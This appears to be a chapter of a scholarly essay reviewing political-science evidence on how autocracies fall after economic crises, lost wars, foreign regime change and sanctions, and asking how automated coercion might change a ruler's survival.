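The data do not identify which rulers had blundered, but they show how often regimes ended after economic growth slowed. Djuve and colleagues estimated the risk of breakdown in the following year, controlling for income, population, level of democracy, region and the age of the regime. For 1946 to 2013, their figures imply that a fall of ten percentage points in growth raises the odds of breakdown by about half. A regime with a 4% chance of ending in a given year would then have a 6% chance, so it would still probably survive. Over the whole period from 1789 to 2014, the same fall raises the odds by only about a sixth.

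The link with growth depends on the type of ending. The same fall in growth is associated with about 9% higher odds of an ending by coup and about 16% higher odds of one by popular uprising. The relationship is statistically weaker for defeat in war, and it is unclear whether there is one for guided changes. Going by these estimates, economic trouble ends regimes mainly through officers and crowds, the two groups that automated coercion would be meant to defeat. However, the estimates show a correlation, and slow growth has many causes besides a ruler's mistakes.

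Economic crises can also help a ruler gain more power. Djuve examined changes led by incumbents, this time including self-coups, and found that crises made them more likely, but only when the change did not bring democracy. In Peru, for example, Alberto Fujimori won the presidency during an economic collapse and carried out a self-coup in 1992. Leaders can use an emergency to justify powers that their colleagues and the public would otherwise refuse them. Djuve found no overall pattern to match an earlier theory that crises force rulers to concede democracy to avoid revolution, although Zambia seems to fit it.

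Some recorded endings left the ruler stronger. The Historical Regimes Data records a Russian regime as ending in a self-coup on 4 March 2012, the day Vladimir Putin won a presidential election marked by widespread fraud. He began the next regime as its president.

### Final blows and earlier causes

The table lists only one main cause per ending, which hides other contributing causes. In Mexico, the government of Vicente Guerrero fell in December 1829 and that of his successor, Anastasio Bustamante, in January 1833. Djuve and colleagues recorded both a coup and a civil war as contributing to each ending, but they chose the coup as the main cause in 1829 and the civil war in 1833. Both choices are defensible, but the opposite choice in either case would have moved that regime to a different row of the table.

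Lost wars are the cause most obscured by counting only the final blow, so such counts are likely to understate how often a military disaster began the process. None of Russia's eight recorded endings between 1801 and 2012 has defeat by another state as its main cause. Three are recorded as popular uprisings: the revolution that produced the constitution of 1906, and the two revolutions of 1917. Yet Russia had lost a war to Japan in 1905 and was losing one to Germany in 1917. The fall of Napoleon III in France in 1870 does count as defeat in war, although a crowd in Paris helped to proclaim the republic after the Prussians had captured him. Under the rules that Geddes and colleagues use, Argentina's junta ended by election, although it never recovered from its defeat in the Falklands.

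Other features of the longer list also raise war's share. The list includes small states such as Hanover, Hesse-Kassel and Nassau, which Prussia annexed after the war of 1866 and which could hardly have resisted a great power however loyal their soldiers were. It also counts foreign occupations as regimes, so in three of Serbia's five endings through war between states, the loser was a foreign power: the Ottoman Empire in 1878, Austria-Hungary in 1918 and Germany in 1945. And it includes democracies, such as the French Third Republic, which fell to the German invasion of 1940. War's fourth place in the ranking therefore exaggerates how often a foreign enemy has destroyed an established autocracy.

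A few unstable countries also have a large effect on the counts. Bolivia, Mexico and Peru together have 129 recorded regimes, nearly 7% of the total, while Sweden has seven and Japan six. To check the coding, a second researcher coded six Latin American countries, most of them chosen because they were difficult. The two codings agreed on both the date and the type of ending for 39 of 52 regimes, and on only the date for five more. Small differences between adjacent ranks therefore mean little, though the broad order is probably sound.

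Neither list can show how dangerous a blunder is to a ruler, because both count only regimes' endings and omit the blunders that rulers survived. Saddam Hussein's regime is counted once, for its fall to the 2003 invasion, but its survival of the 1991 defeat in Kuwait is not recorded. Estimating the risk requires a list of rulers who suffered a disaster, including those who stayed in power.

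## Statistical studies of leaders who lost wars

Political scientists have compiled lists of lost wars and the leaders who lost them, because historians record who fought, who won and who held office at the time. They compare how long leaders stayed in office after a victory or a defeat with how long they stayed in peacetime. The studies disagree about whether defeat shortens a leader's time in office more in democracies or in autocracies, partly because the researchers set up their statistics differently.

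### Whether defeat costs autocrats more than democrats

Bueno de Mesquita and Siverson (1995), in *War and the Survival of Political Leaders*, estimated how long leaders stayed in office after their states began fighting international wars between 1816 and 1975. Defeat and heavy losses made leaders of every kind more likely to lose office. Long experience in office reduced this risk, more so for autocrats than for democratic leaders. Many readers concluded that defeat endangers democratic leaders more than autocrats. That reading fits selectorate theory, in which a small winning coalition is easier to keep loyal after a failed policy than millions of voters.

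Giacomo Chiozza and Hein Goemans found nearly the opposite in *International Conflict and the Tenure of Leaders* (2004). Defeat shortened the tenure of autocrats but not that of democrats.

Debs and Goemans (2010), in *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War*, criticized the earlier design for assuming that a war's outcome has the same effect under every regime type. Suppose that defeat triples an autocrat's risk of losing office and leaves a democratic leader's unchanged. A statistical model with one term for defeat and a separate term for regime type will estimate a single effect of defeat, somewhere between the two, and apply it to both leaders. Such a model cannot show whether defeat raises the risk more for autocrats or for democratic leaders, however strong the pattern in the data. To test for a difference, researchers need to add a term that combines defeat with regime type.

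Debs and Goemans allowed for that difference in a study of 1,860 leaders between 1919 and 2003. They used a Cox hazard model. A hazard is the risk that a leader who is still in office will lose it at a given moment. The model lets this risk rise or fall over a leader's time in office in whatever way fits the data, and estimates how much each circumstance multiplies it:

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

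Here h₀(t) is the underlying risk after t years in office, each x is a circumstance such as a recent defeat, and each b is the coefficient that measures its effect. A coefficient of zero leaves the risk unchanged. The estimates also include leaders who were still in power when the data end, since they lasted at least that long.

A nondemocratic leader who loses a war runs about 2.3 times the risk of losing office that he would run in peacetime (the coefficient for defeat is 0.843, and exp(0.843) ≈ 2.3). If his risk over the next year would have been 10%, defeat raises it to about 22%. Victory greatly lowers an autocrat's risk. The tenure of democratic leaders depends relatively little on how a war ends.

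The evidence that autocrats and democrats differ is weaker than the evidence that defeat harms autocrats. The difference is significant only at about the 10 percent level, while political scientists usually use a 5 percent threshold. If regime type made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten. The uncertainty may be partly due to the small number of defeated democrats. Bueno de Mesquita and Siverson found that democratic leaders choose wars they are less likely to lose.

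### How defeated leaders lose office

After a defeat, some leaders lose an election and others lose power to soldiers. Goemans (2008), in *Which Way Out?*, separated regular from irregular removals for 2,130 leaders from 164 countries between 1919 and 2003. A regular removal follows the country's rules or conventions, as when a leader loses an election or reaches a term limit. Irregular removals, which include coups, revolts, assassinations and defeats in civil war, break those rules or conventions, nearly always through force or the threat of it.

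Defeat in war had no clear effect on regular removal, but it multiplied the risk of irregular removal by about eight in the year of the defeat. Goemans assumed that the effect fades over time, so the multiplier falls to about three in the second year and two in the third. Losing an international crisis that stopped short of war also raised the risk of irregular removal, but by less.

Defeat gives officers a motive for a coup and makes one easier to carry out. It often leads to a reorganisation of the armed forces, which threatens the careers of officers who performed badly, and the victor may demand a treaty that limits the size of the army. Officers can try to prevent both by taking power. They also face less resistance than usual, because a heavy defeat is a public sign of the leader's incompetence.

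Starting a conflict had the opposite effect. In the year a leader started one, his risk of irregular removal was about a third of what it would have been in peacetime, before any effect of the outcome. Goemans suggests that this may be because the people most likely to overthrow him are busy at the front. In 1978, two Ugandan army regiments revolted against the country's ruler, Idi Amin. He crushed the revolt and sent soldiers into Tanzania after the survivors, which started a war. Tanzanian troops later found the bodies of 120 Ugandan soldiers in an area where no Tanzanian troops had been, and concluded that Amin's men had executed mutineers and left them there to look like battle casualties. Tanzania's army and Ugandan exiles drove Amin out of the capital in 1979.

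Goemans used his estimates to work out what would happen to a typical leader who had come to power irregularly. The table compares a leader who stays at peace with one who starts a war in his first year and loses it. Mixed regimes have some features of both autocracy and democracy.

| Type of regime | Chance of irregular removal within five years, at peace | The same chance after starting and losing a war |
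|---|---|---|
| Autocracy | 21% | 43% |
| Mixed regime | 33% | 62% |
| Presidential democracy | 14% | 30% |
| Parliamentary democracy | 8% | 19% |

The rows differ because the leaders start with different levels of risk. The model behind the table applies the same multiplier for defeat to every regime, a limitation that Debs and Goemans later criticised in the 1995 study. But Goemans also analysed the regime types separately, and defeat in war still raised the risk of irregular removal in each. This result and the finding that defeat leaves democrats' tenure unchanged can both be true, because coups against democrats are so rare that even doubling the risk adds little to their overall chance of losing office, which comes mostly from elections.

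By these estimates, 57% of the defeated autocrats would avoid irregular removal for at least five years. Most of them would probably still be in power, since autocrats seldom leave by regular means in their first five years. Losing a war therefore puts an autocrat in much more danger, but he is still more likely than not to survive it.

People inside the country carried out most of the irregular removals. Of the 478 that Goemans counts between 1919 and 2003, foreign forces carried out 43. These totals include democratic leaders and peacetime coups, so the foreign share after lost wars is probably higher than one in eleven. The totals also do not separate officers from civilian insiders, but individual cases include both. Bolivian officers deposed two presidents, Daniel Salamanca and José Luis Tejada Sorzano, over the Chaco War against Paraguay in the 1930s. Greek officers forced King Constantine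 I to abdicate in 1922 after a disastrous war with Turkey. After the Allies landed in Sicily in 1943, Fascist Party leaders voted against Mussolini, and the king dismissed him and had him arrested.

### Why a ruler who fears removal will not make concessions

Leaders have good reason to care how they lose office. Goemans found that 8% of those who left by regular means suffered exile, prison or death within a year, compared with 80% of those whom opponents removed by irregular means.

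Debs and Goemans built a formal model around this difference. Two states are in dispute, and each leader can offer concessions or fight. War destroys things both sides value, so some settlement would usually leave both countries better off than fighting. But a leader also weighs his own prospects. In the model, he concedes more readily if the outcome has little effect on his hold on office, and if losing office would not be very bad for him.

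A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this works. A ruler loses 20 if his opponents remove him, 10 for the office and 10 for the prison sentence that follows. Giving up a province would bring a 40% chance of removal, so his expected loss from conceding is 8. If he fights instead, he has an even chance of winning. His chance of removal is 5% after a victory and 60% after a defeat, which averages 32.5% and gives an expected loss of 6.5. Damage from the war adds 1, bringing his expected loss from fighting to 7.5, so he fights.

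If someone could guarantee him a safe retirement, he would lose only 10 if removed. He would then lose 4 by conceding and 4.25 by fighting, so he would give up the province. He would also give it up if his chance of removal were the same whatever he did, because fighting would then only add the damage of the war.

Debs and Goemans tested the model on different kinds of autocracy and found that it correctly predicted which were more likely to be involved in wars. Goemans had earlier used the same reasoning to explain why German and Russian leaders kept fighting the First World War after realising they were losing.

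Civil wars show a similar pattern. Prorok (2015), in *Leader Incentives and Civil War Outcomes*, compared leaders responsible for a civil war with leaders who had no connection to the decision to fight. The responsible leaders were 69% less likely to make concessions to end the war, and about four times as likely (315% more) to finish with either a major victory or a total defeat. Fear of punishment can therefore make a blunder worse, because a ruler who might have accepted a limited loss keeps fighting and risks losing everything.

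### Which autocrats pay for a defeat

Autocracies differ in who, if anyone, can remove the leader, but Debs and Goemans found no difference between types of autocracy in how strongly defeat affects a leader's chances of losing office. On this account, a personalist ruler would be no safer after a defeat than the head of a junta. They found that the types do differ in what happens to leaders after they lose office. Personalist rulers, for example, have much more to fear from removal than party leaders do, as the figures from Geddes and colleagues showed.

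Croco and Weeks (2016) argue in *War outcomes and leader tenure* that earlier researchers had overlooked two conditions for punishing a leader who loses a war. The leader has to be culpable, meaning that people can reasonably blame him for the country's entry into the war, and vulnerable, meaning that the country has institutions through which others can remove him.

*The Decider's Dilemma* (Croco 2011) defines a leader as culpable if he was in office when the war began, or if he took over during the war and had a political connection to a culpable predecessor. A general who seizes power during a failing war, with no ties to the government that started it, can make peace without taking the blame. Croco's *Understanding Leader Behavior* describes a dataset of 85 wars in which 291 states took part under 396 leaders, so the leader who ended a war was often not the one who had begun it.

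The concept of vulnerability draws on Jessica Weeks's classification of autocracies, which she outlines in an interview on Wisconsin's *Politics & Government*. Bosses and strongmen are personalist leaders whom nobody checks. In a junta, senior officers have influence over the leader. In what Weeks calls a machine, a political machine such as a ruling party, civilian elites have that influence. These officers or party chiefs can remove a leader who fails, so he is vulnerable in a way that a strongman usually is not.

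Croco and Weeks applied both conditions to leaders who had fought wars since 1945, controlling for economic growth, the leader's age, civil war and whether the leader had founded the regime. The outcome of the war affected the tenure of culpable democrats and of vulnerable, culpable autocrats, but not that of less vulnerable autocrats, even those who had started the war.

Weeks, in *Dictators at War and Peace* (2014), similarly finds that some autocrats face punishment at home for failures abroad, while others can survive all but the most serious military defeats. Personalist rulers often escape punishment because they choose who holds the important posts and have separate agencies watching the army and each other. Their subordinates may be just as angry about a defeat as the officers of a junta, but they have no committee that could vote the leader out and no safe way to learn who would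 join them. The Argentine commanders who removed Galtieri, by contrast, already belonged to a body that chose the president.

Saddam Hussein is the best-known example of a personalist ruler who survived losing a war. The Cato Institute's *Why Putin May Endure* adds Omar al-Bashir of Sudan, whose war against southern rebels ended in failure in 2005 and led to the independence of South Sudan. Bashir stayed in power until 2019, when his own generals removed him during mass protests over the economy. His case suggests that insiders who tolerate a ruler's first disaster may still remove him after a later one.

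The two sets of findings can both be right, because an average can combine a large effect on some rulers with no effect on others. If half of all defeated autocrats faced 3.6 times their peacetime risk and the other half faced no extra risk, the average would be about 2.3, the figure Debs and Goemans found. Broad labels can also hide this difference, since a military regime may be a committee that replaces its president or the personal rule of one general. Croco advises researchers to look at the supporters a leader cannot do without, instead of the type of regime.

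Few autocrats have lost wars, so failing to find a difference between types is also weak evidence that none exists. Croco and Weeks's account fits the cases better but has a similar weakness, because sorting so few defeats by culpability and vulnerability leaves even fewer in each group.

### Problems in reading the results

All these studies follow leaders, not regimes, so Galtieri's removal counts as a penalty for defeat even though the junta stayed in power. Geddes and colleagues found that regimes ended with their leaders 45% of the time. As a rough guide, at that rate a defeated autocrat's 43% chance of irregular removal would mean about a one in five chance of regime breakdown within five years. The true figure may be higher, since a regime is more likely to end when its leader falls to a revolt or an invasion than when the leader dies in office.

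A ruler's security also affects whether he goes to war. A ruler who already expects a coup has less to lose from a gamble, as Amin's invasion of Tanzania illustrates. Such a ruler might well have fallen without a war, so some of the danger that the studies attribute to defeat may have existed beforehand. Conversely, rulers who would certainly fall after a defeat have reason to avoid wars they might lose, which would keep the most fragile cases out of the data and make defeat look safer than it is. Goemans considers both possibilities and notes that a full correction would require a much more complex model.

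A regime may also lose a war because it is already falling apart. Disloyal officers or deserting soldiers can cause both the defeat and the ruler's fall. The two events would then be correlated even if the defeat contributed little to the fall.

### What the record implies for an automated regime

If rulers are vulnerable because insiders are able to act against them, defeat should be less dangerous for a ruler who has replaced those insiders with machines. The average multiplier of 2.3 would then be too high for him. Personalist rulers would be a better comparison, since Croco and Weeks found that war outcomes had no effect on the tenure of autocrats who were hard to remove. But even Saddam Hussein needed human guards, and an officer near him could have acted alone. A ruler without such guards might be safer after a defeat than any ruler in the data.

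Automation would protect a ruler who lost a war only if it changed who could remove him. If Argentina's junta had fought in the Falklands with autonomous weapons instead of conscripts, the three service commanders could still have dismissed President Galtieri afterwards, provided that the weapons and guards in Buenos Aires obeyed them as well as him. Replacing the conscripts would have changed little, because conscripts did not remove him.

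Automating the army would also change what happens when defeated forces come home. After losing their wars, the Bolivian and Greek armies still had enough men and weapons to overthrow their governments. Machines would not return angry about the defeat or have careers to protect from a postwar reorganisation. The war would still leave the ruler with fewer forces to resist an invader, so the risk of removal by the victor would remain.

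Automation's effect on the number of wars is harder to predict. In Debs and Goemans's model, a ruler is more willing to make concessions if his hold on power does not depend on a war's outcome. A ruler with automated coercion would also have no mutinous regiments to send abroad, which would remove one of Amin's motives for fighting. But Weeks finds that bosses and strongmen start more conflicts than leaders who answer to a civilian elite, partly because nobody can punish them for a reckless decision. The same ruler might therefore start wars that a party leadership would have forbidden, and then accept a limited defeat that a more frightened ruler would have fought on to avoid.

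## Foreign conquest and imposed regime change

A ruler who replaces his soldiers, police and officials with machines still has no control over an invading army, so a foreign power could remove him. Automation could make him harder to defeat, however, because some invasions have succeeded quickly only after human defenders deserted, surrendered or stood aside.

### How often outsiders remove governments

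The political scientist Alexander Downes compiled a list of foreign-imposed regime changes, in which one state forces out the government of another, for his book *Catastrophic Success* (2021). *Overthrowing Governments Is a Giant Failure* (Swanson 2022), a review by an anti-war campaigner, reports 120 successful cases between 1816 and 2008, or about one every nineteen months. The United States took part in 33, Britain and the Soviet Union in 16 each, and Prussia or Germany in 14. Some small states also took part, including Guatemala in eight cases and El Salvador in five. Honduras lost its government this way eight times, Afghanistan six, and Nicaragua and the Dominican Republic five times each.

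Fewer than 120 regimes ended, because the list includes cases in which outsiders removed the leader but left the institutions in place. These cases are the first of Downes's three main categories, according to a note on the book from PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo.

Foreign governments often try to overthrow a regime by supporting people inside the country. *The Regime Change Temptation in Venezuela* (Downes and O'Rourke, 2025) draws on O'Rourke's study of 64 covert American attempts to overthrow governments during the Cold War. Support for dissidents toppled the government only about one time in ten. Fomenting a coup worked better, as in Iran in 1953, but a coup needs officers willing to carry it out. A US-backed uprising against Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, collapsed in 2019 when his military refused to defect. A ruler with automated forces would have few officers for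 a foreign agency to recruit, though the agency might try to recruit his programmers instead.

Threats and bombing have rarely removed foreign leaders. Downes and O'Rourke found that threats of force have driven out leaders only in tiny states facing a great power that could overrun them, as when Stalin forced out the governments of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in 1940. They also wrote that the United States had never ousted a foreign leader through air power alone. Bombing has only a slim chance of provoking a coup or an uprising, because soldiers are unlikely to turn on their government while fighting a foreign enemy and civilians find it hard to organise under bombardment. Against an automated regime, even that chance would disappear, and the bombers would have to destroy the ruler's machines or kill him.

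It is odd that strong states overthrow weak ones, since a weak government has good reason to give in first. Melissa Willard-Foster, another political scientist, argued in a talk at Harvard's Belfer Center that major powers depose a regime when making it comply would cost them more than a war. According to her University of Vermont profile, her data cover 133 cases, and leaders with weak support at home can look more costly to coerce than to overthrow. Such a leader may lose office if he gives in to a foreign power, and his domestic rivals offer that power allies and a replacement.

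If Willard-Foster is right, automated coercion would also protect a ruler by giving foreign powers more reason to bargain with him and less reason to invade. He could hand over a province or an oilfield without fearing a revolt, and foreign powers would find nobody in the country able to take his place.

Downes and O'Rourke report that nearly half of the leaders whom foreign powers installed later lost office by force. Downes's book also finds that civil war is more likely after imposed regime change, according to the Institute for Security and Conflict Studies, which he co-directs. He gives two reasons. An invasion can scatter the defeated army, whose men then start an insurgency, and the new leader has to satisfy both a foreign patron and his own people, who want different things.

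Both problems might be smaller in an automated state. An automated army would not break up into an armed insurgency after defeat, and a new leader who took over working robot police would have less to fear from an angry public. So conquest could end one automated regime and leave a more durable one in its place.

### Armies that fought on and armies that went home

Nazi Germany kept control of its population almost until foreign armies had occupied the country. On 20 July 1944, with the war clearly going badly, Colonel Claus von Stauffenberg planted a bomb that injured Hitler but did not kill him. Officers in Berlin then ordered a guard battalion to seal off the government quarter. Its commander, Major Otto Remer, spoke to Hitler by telephone and used the battalion against the plotters instead, and the coup was over by the end of the night.

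The war went on for almost ten more months. The historian Rüdiger Overmans estimates that 5.3 million German soldiers died in it, about half of them after the plot. Fear kept some men fighting. The German military executed at least 15,000 of its own soldiers in the Second World War, compared with 48 in the First. Many also dreaded what a Soviet victory would bring. Ian Kershaw, in *The End* (2011), attributes much of the regime's endurance to how Hitler had organised his rule. Hitler's subordinates competed with each other for his favour and had no equivalent of the council in which Italy's Fascist leaders could vote against Mussolini.

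Hitler killed himself on 30 April 1945, when Soviet troops were a few hundred metres from his bunker. The regime briefly survived him under his chosen successor, Admiral Karl Dönitz, who led a government in the far north of Germany until British troops arrested its members on 23 May.

Some Germans did stop obeying in the last weeks. In April, more than 300,000 soldiers surrendered in the Ruhr, an industrial region in the west. In March, Hitler had ordered the destruction of Germany's factories, bridges and power stations. His armaments minister, Albert Speer, obstructed this with the help of local officials and managers. Automated demolition systems might have carried out the order.

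Uganda's army gave way much faster. Tanzanian troops crossed the border in January 1979 after Idi Amin's attack on their country, and many Ugandan units fled or mutinied. Amin came to rely on soldiers Muammar Qaddafi sent from Libya, and the capital, Kampala, fell in April. Tanzania lost fewer than 400 soldiers in the war.

Cambodia's ruling Khmer Rouge provoked Vietnam, a much stronger neighbour, by raiding its border villages. In 1978 they also purged their own forces in the east, which drove some commanders to flee to Vietnam. Vietnam invaded that December with about 150,000 troops, took the capital in two weeks and made one of those commanders, Heng Samrin, head of a new government. The Khmer Rouge leaders escaped towards Thailand and fought on from the border into the 1990s.

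Many Iraqi units dissolved in 2003 before American ground troops reached them. American aircraft had dropped millions of leaflets urging soldiers not to fight, and many went home. Others deserted after air attacks, including men from the Republican Guard, the army's best-equipped force. Baghdad fell on 9 April, three weeks after the invasion began. Fewer than 200 American and British soldiers had died by 1 May, when President George W. Bush announced the end of major combat. By comparison, the Soviet and Polish armies lost about 80,000 men, dead or missing, in the three weeks of their final offensive against Berlin. American technology explains much of the difference, but Iraqi soldiers' unwillingness to fight for Saddam Hussein also saved many of the invaders' lives.

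Leaflets urging surrender would have no effect on automated defenders, which would keep firing until the attackers destroyed or jammed them, their ammunition or power ran out, or someone with authority over them ordered a stop. An invader might have to fight for each city as the Soviet army fought for Berlin. A government willing to lose 200 soldiers to remove a dictator may be unwilling to lose tens of thousands, although an invader with robot troops would risk fewer lives.

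An automated army could also collapse in a way that a human army could not. Drones of the same model are likely to share software flaws, and an attacker who found such a flaw might disable all of them within hours.

### Why armies built to prevent coups fight badly

Saddam's coup-proofing also weakened his army in 2003 and made Baghdad harder to defend. He feared a coup or an uprising more than an American advance on the city, so he allowed only one specially trusted force, the Special Republican Guard, inside it and discouraged commanders from talking to each other. He also left bridges standing that the Americans could use, because he might need to send troops across them to put down a revolt in the south.

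Caitlin Talmadge, in *The Dictator's Army* (2015), studied how precautions against coups affect an army's fighting ability. She compared how the armies of North and South Vietnam, and of Iran and Iraq during their war of 1980 to 1988, promoted officers, trained, organised command and shared information. Rulers who feared coups tended to promote for loyalty, restrict training, keep decisions in the capital and stop units from communicating directly. Their armies then struggled with complicated operations, such as coordinating tanks, infantry and artillery.

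Changes within a single army are especially informative because the country's wealth and culture stay much the same. Early in the war with Iran, Iraqi officers needed approval from above for even small movements. After Iran captured the Faw peninsula in 1986, Saddam let the Republican Guard train seriously and gave competent officers more freedom. In April 1988, Iraqi forces retook Faw in less than two days, though they also used chemical weapons, so better command was not the only reason. Ulrich Pilster and Tobias Böhmelt found a similar pattern across wars between states from 1967 to 1999. The more a state had coup-proofed its army, the worse its losses were relative to the enemy's.

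Fear of punishment also makes generals fight worse. *Rulers and Generals* (Kedziora and Stone, 2009) models a general who knows more than the ruler about whether an attack is likely to succeed. The ruler sees only the result and uses it to judge whether the general is competent. Unlike a democratic leader, an autocrat cannot credibly promise to let a failed general retire, partly because a disgraced general might join a coup.

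In an example with invented numbers, a general has a 75% chance of winning if he attacks. As a patriot, he values victory at 2 and defeat at −2, so attacking is worth 1 to him on average. The ruler will dismiss him if he loses. If dismissal means retirement, which he values at −1, the risk lowers the value of attacking by only 0.25, and he attacks. If it means execution, which he values at −10, the risk lowers it by 2.5, and he doesn't attack.

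In Kedziora and Stone's model, generals with a good reputation protect it by avoiding battle. A general whom the ruler rates below his possible replacements will lose his command if he does nothing, so he attacks even when the odds are poor. Generals therefore become more reckless when an autocrat begins to lose a war, and a first setback can lead to a series of disastrous gambles.

A ruler with machines in place of officers could drop many of these precautions. He could let units share information, give the best commanding software control of whole armies, and replace it after a failure without fearing revenge. He would probably lose fewer wars, though how many fewer is unknown. Kedziora and Stone cite several studies finding that democracies win more of their wars than autocracies do, and with smaller losses. Automation would reduce that advantage if much of it comes from better relations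 between rulers and generals, but might change little if it comes from choosing wars carefully.

The ruler might also come to fear that a programmer or a foreign hacker could turn his machines against him. He might then cut the links between units, block software updates or insist on approving every large attack himself. Saddam restricted his officers in much the same way, and restricting the machines would probably do similar damage in battle.

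### Venezuela after the capture of its president

American forces seized President Maduro in Caracas in January 2026 and flew him to the United States, where he is in jail awaiting trial on drug trafficking charges. According to *Venezuela Needs Regime Change* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2026), the operation took a few hours, no Americans died, and Venezuelan officials essentially watched, "unable or unwilling to respond". Downes and O'Rourke had cited an estimate from October 2025 that a ground invasion would need at least 50,000 troops. The raid required far fewer troops because the Americans took only the president and his wife.

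Maduro's regime stayed in power. His vice president, Delcy Rodríguez, became acting president and kept its institutions and many of the ruling party's hardliners. An analysis from Brookings, a Washington research institute, describes American plans as leaving the regime in place "essentially in its entirety". Goemans, whose studies of defeated leaders appear above, told the University of Rochester that the armed forces had propped up Maduro and had no reason to give up power now.

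Events since then mostly support him. In June the Venezuelan human rights group LabPaz found continued repression and no verifiable signs of a democratic opening (Barraez, *Cinco meses del interinato*, 2026). Rodríguez's 180-day mandate was due to expire in early July, days after an earthquake that killed more than 2,500 people, and *Six months after Maduro's capture, Rodríguez's interim mandate expires after the quake* (MercoPress, 2026) reported that it was unclear what would follow. She was still acting president on 29 October, when she promised elections under a renewed electoral authority (Martinez, *Venezuela Promises Vote but Names No Date*, 2026). In November she told *The New Yorker* that she had never wished to take part in elections (Runrun.es, *«Nunca he deseado participar en elecciones» y otras revelaciones de Delcy Rodríguez*, 2026).

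The US government had little reason to go further. Rodríguez accommodated American economic interests, American oil companies received licences to resume work in Venezuela, and President Donald Trump praised her in March for "doing a great job". As of September, American officials still considered the country unready for a democratic vote, according to *Sin elecciones a la vista* (Rey Maté, 2026).

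Whether the regime has survived depends partly on how much control the United States has gained. If Washington now decides who may govern Venezuela, the rules for choosing leaders have changed even though the same people hold office. Brookings describes a plan to steer Venezuelan policy on oil, Cuba and drugs by threatening to block oil exports. That is a great deal of influence, but it falls short of choosing the president. The regime may also still break up from within. *Venezuela Needs Regime Change* notes that dictatorships become more likely to democratise once their founders are gone, as Venezuela eventually did after its ruler Juan Vicente Gómez died in 1935.

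In Iraq, by contrast, Saddam's regime ended in April 2003, but American troops did not find him until December. The invaders had occupied the capital and broken up the ruling party and the army, while in Venezuela they left both party and army in place.

Rodríguez could take over because generals, judges and ministers accepted her as president. If a ruler's machines obeyed only him, his capture might leave nobody able to command them. The regime could end that day, or the machines might go on enforcing his last instructions, or the captors might force him to hand over control. A ruler who had replaced his colleagues with machines would be safer from a coup but more exposed to a raid like the one on Caracas. He could reduce the second risk by giving an heir access to the machines, but the heir could then use them against him.

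### Strength, cost and nuclear weapons

Conquest can threaten a ruler only if some outside power is strong enough to defeat him. *Why Foreign-Imposed Regime Change Is Rarely a Path to Democracy* (Downes and Monten, 2013) examined every twentieth-century case and concluded that weak or poor states are the most vulnerable. Large states have seldom lost their governments this way, and defeating Germany took the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain together. Automation could change which states count as weak. A rich country with few people might build a large robot army, while a poor country's millions of soldiers might no longer protect it.

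The outside power also has to be willing to accept the deaths and expense of an invasion. Downes and Monten write that the Iraq war caused about 4,500 American military deaths and, by conservative estimates, over 100,000 Iraqi civilian deaths, and cost more than $4.5 trillion. Memories of such wars make voters reluctant to support new ones. In a September 2025 poll that Downes and O'Rourke cite, 62% of American adults opposed invading Venezuela. Governments can often tolerate a hostile regime instead of removing it, and E-International Relations' *The Poisoned Chalice of Foreign Imposed Regime Change* recommends deterrence for that reason.

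Foreign states' willingness to invade depends heavily on the kind of blunder. Amin and the Khmer Rouge attacked their neighbours, who then had a strong motive to remove them. A ruler who starves or bankrupts his own country gives foreigners much less reason to fight, and nobody invaded North Korea during its famine in the 1990s. If automated coercion prevented his own people from removing him, a ruler could therefore survive almost any disaster that stayed inside his borders.

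Nuclear weapons may rule out conquest. No foreign power has overthrown the government of a state that had its own nuclear weapons. This is limited evidence, since only ten states are known or believed to have built them, and several of those would have been hard to invade anyway. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, in *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy* (2017), argue that the weapons are useful for deterring attack but much less useful for forcing concessions from other states.

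Nuclear weapons do not deter every attack. Argentina seized the Falklands from a nuclear-armed Britain in 1982, and Ukrainian troops occupied part of Russia's Kursk region in 2024. Neither attacker was trying to overthrow the other government, and a ruler facing overthrow would have much less to lose by using his weapons. Qaddafi gave up his nuclear programme in 2003 and fell eight years later to rebels with NATO air support. North Korean officials have cited his fate as a reason to keep their own weapons.

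A nuclear threat now depends on people who might refuse to carry it out. An enemy closing in on a dictator's capital might hope that the dictator's officers would ignore an order to launch. Automating the launch would make the threat more believable by removing that hope, but it would also remove the person who might catch a false alarm. In 1983, a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, received a computer warning of incoming American missiles and correctly reported it as a false alarm.

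Better technology could weaken the deterrent too. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that more accurate missiles and better sensors were making it easier to find and destroy an enemy's nuclear forces. A state with a large lead in AI might eventually disarm an autocrat before he could retaliate. It would have to be very confident of finding every weapon, because the few it missed could destroy several of its cities.

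The Soviet Union still had tens of thousands of nuclear warheads when it broke up in 1991. They had kept foreign armies out but were no use against republics that declared independence or soldiers who would not fire on crowds in Moscow. Automated coercion is meant to deal with internal threats like these. Russia and China already have nuclear weapons, and if either government also successfully automated its coercion, a foreign invasion would be very unlikely to remove it, even after a catastrophic mistake.

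## Studies of sanctions and blockades

Foreign governments that will not risk an invasion can still put a ruler under economic pressure. They can try to turn the population or his backers against him by inflicting hardship, or try to deny him supplies such as fuel, weapons or machine parts. Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, calls the first an economic sanction and the second economic warfare. He measures a sanction by the national income the target loses, and economic warfare by the fall in its military production.

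Hardship can bring down a regime only if people who have lost jobs or gone hungry strike, riot, desert or plot, and the police and soldiers let them. A lack of supplies weakens a regime even if everyone stays loyal, since a tank without fuel stops whether or not its crew supports the ruler. But it seldom ends a regime unless invaders or rebels exploit the weakness. Many embargoes combine both kinds of pressure, as when a ban on fuel grounds aircraft and leaves households cold.

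### How often sanctions have worked

Most research on sanctions starts from a list of cases that Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott first published in the 1980s. They scored each case from 1 to 4 on how far the sanctioning government got what it wanted, and again on how much the sanctions contributed. They multiplied the two scores and counted 9 or more as a success, so a modest contribution to a partly achieved goal was enough. Of the 115 cases since 1914 in the 1990 edition, 40 counted as successes, about a third.

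Pape re-examined the 40 successes and accepted five. Of the other 35, he concluded that force had decided 18, the target had made no real concession in eight, six were commercial disputes, and three were impossible to judge. Even the five he accepted included minor matters, such as the Soviet Union's release of six British prisoners in 1933.

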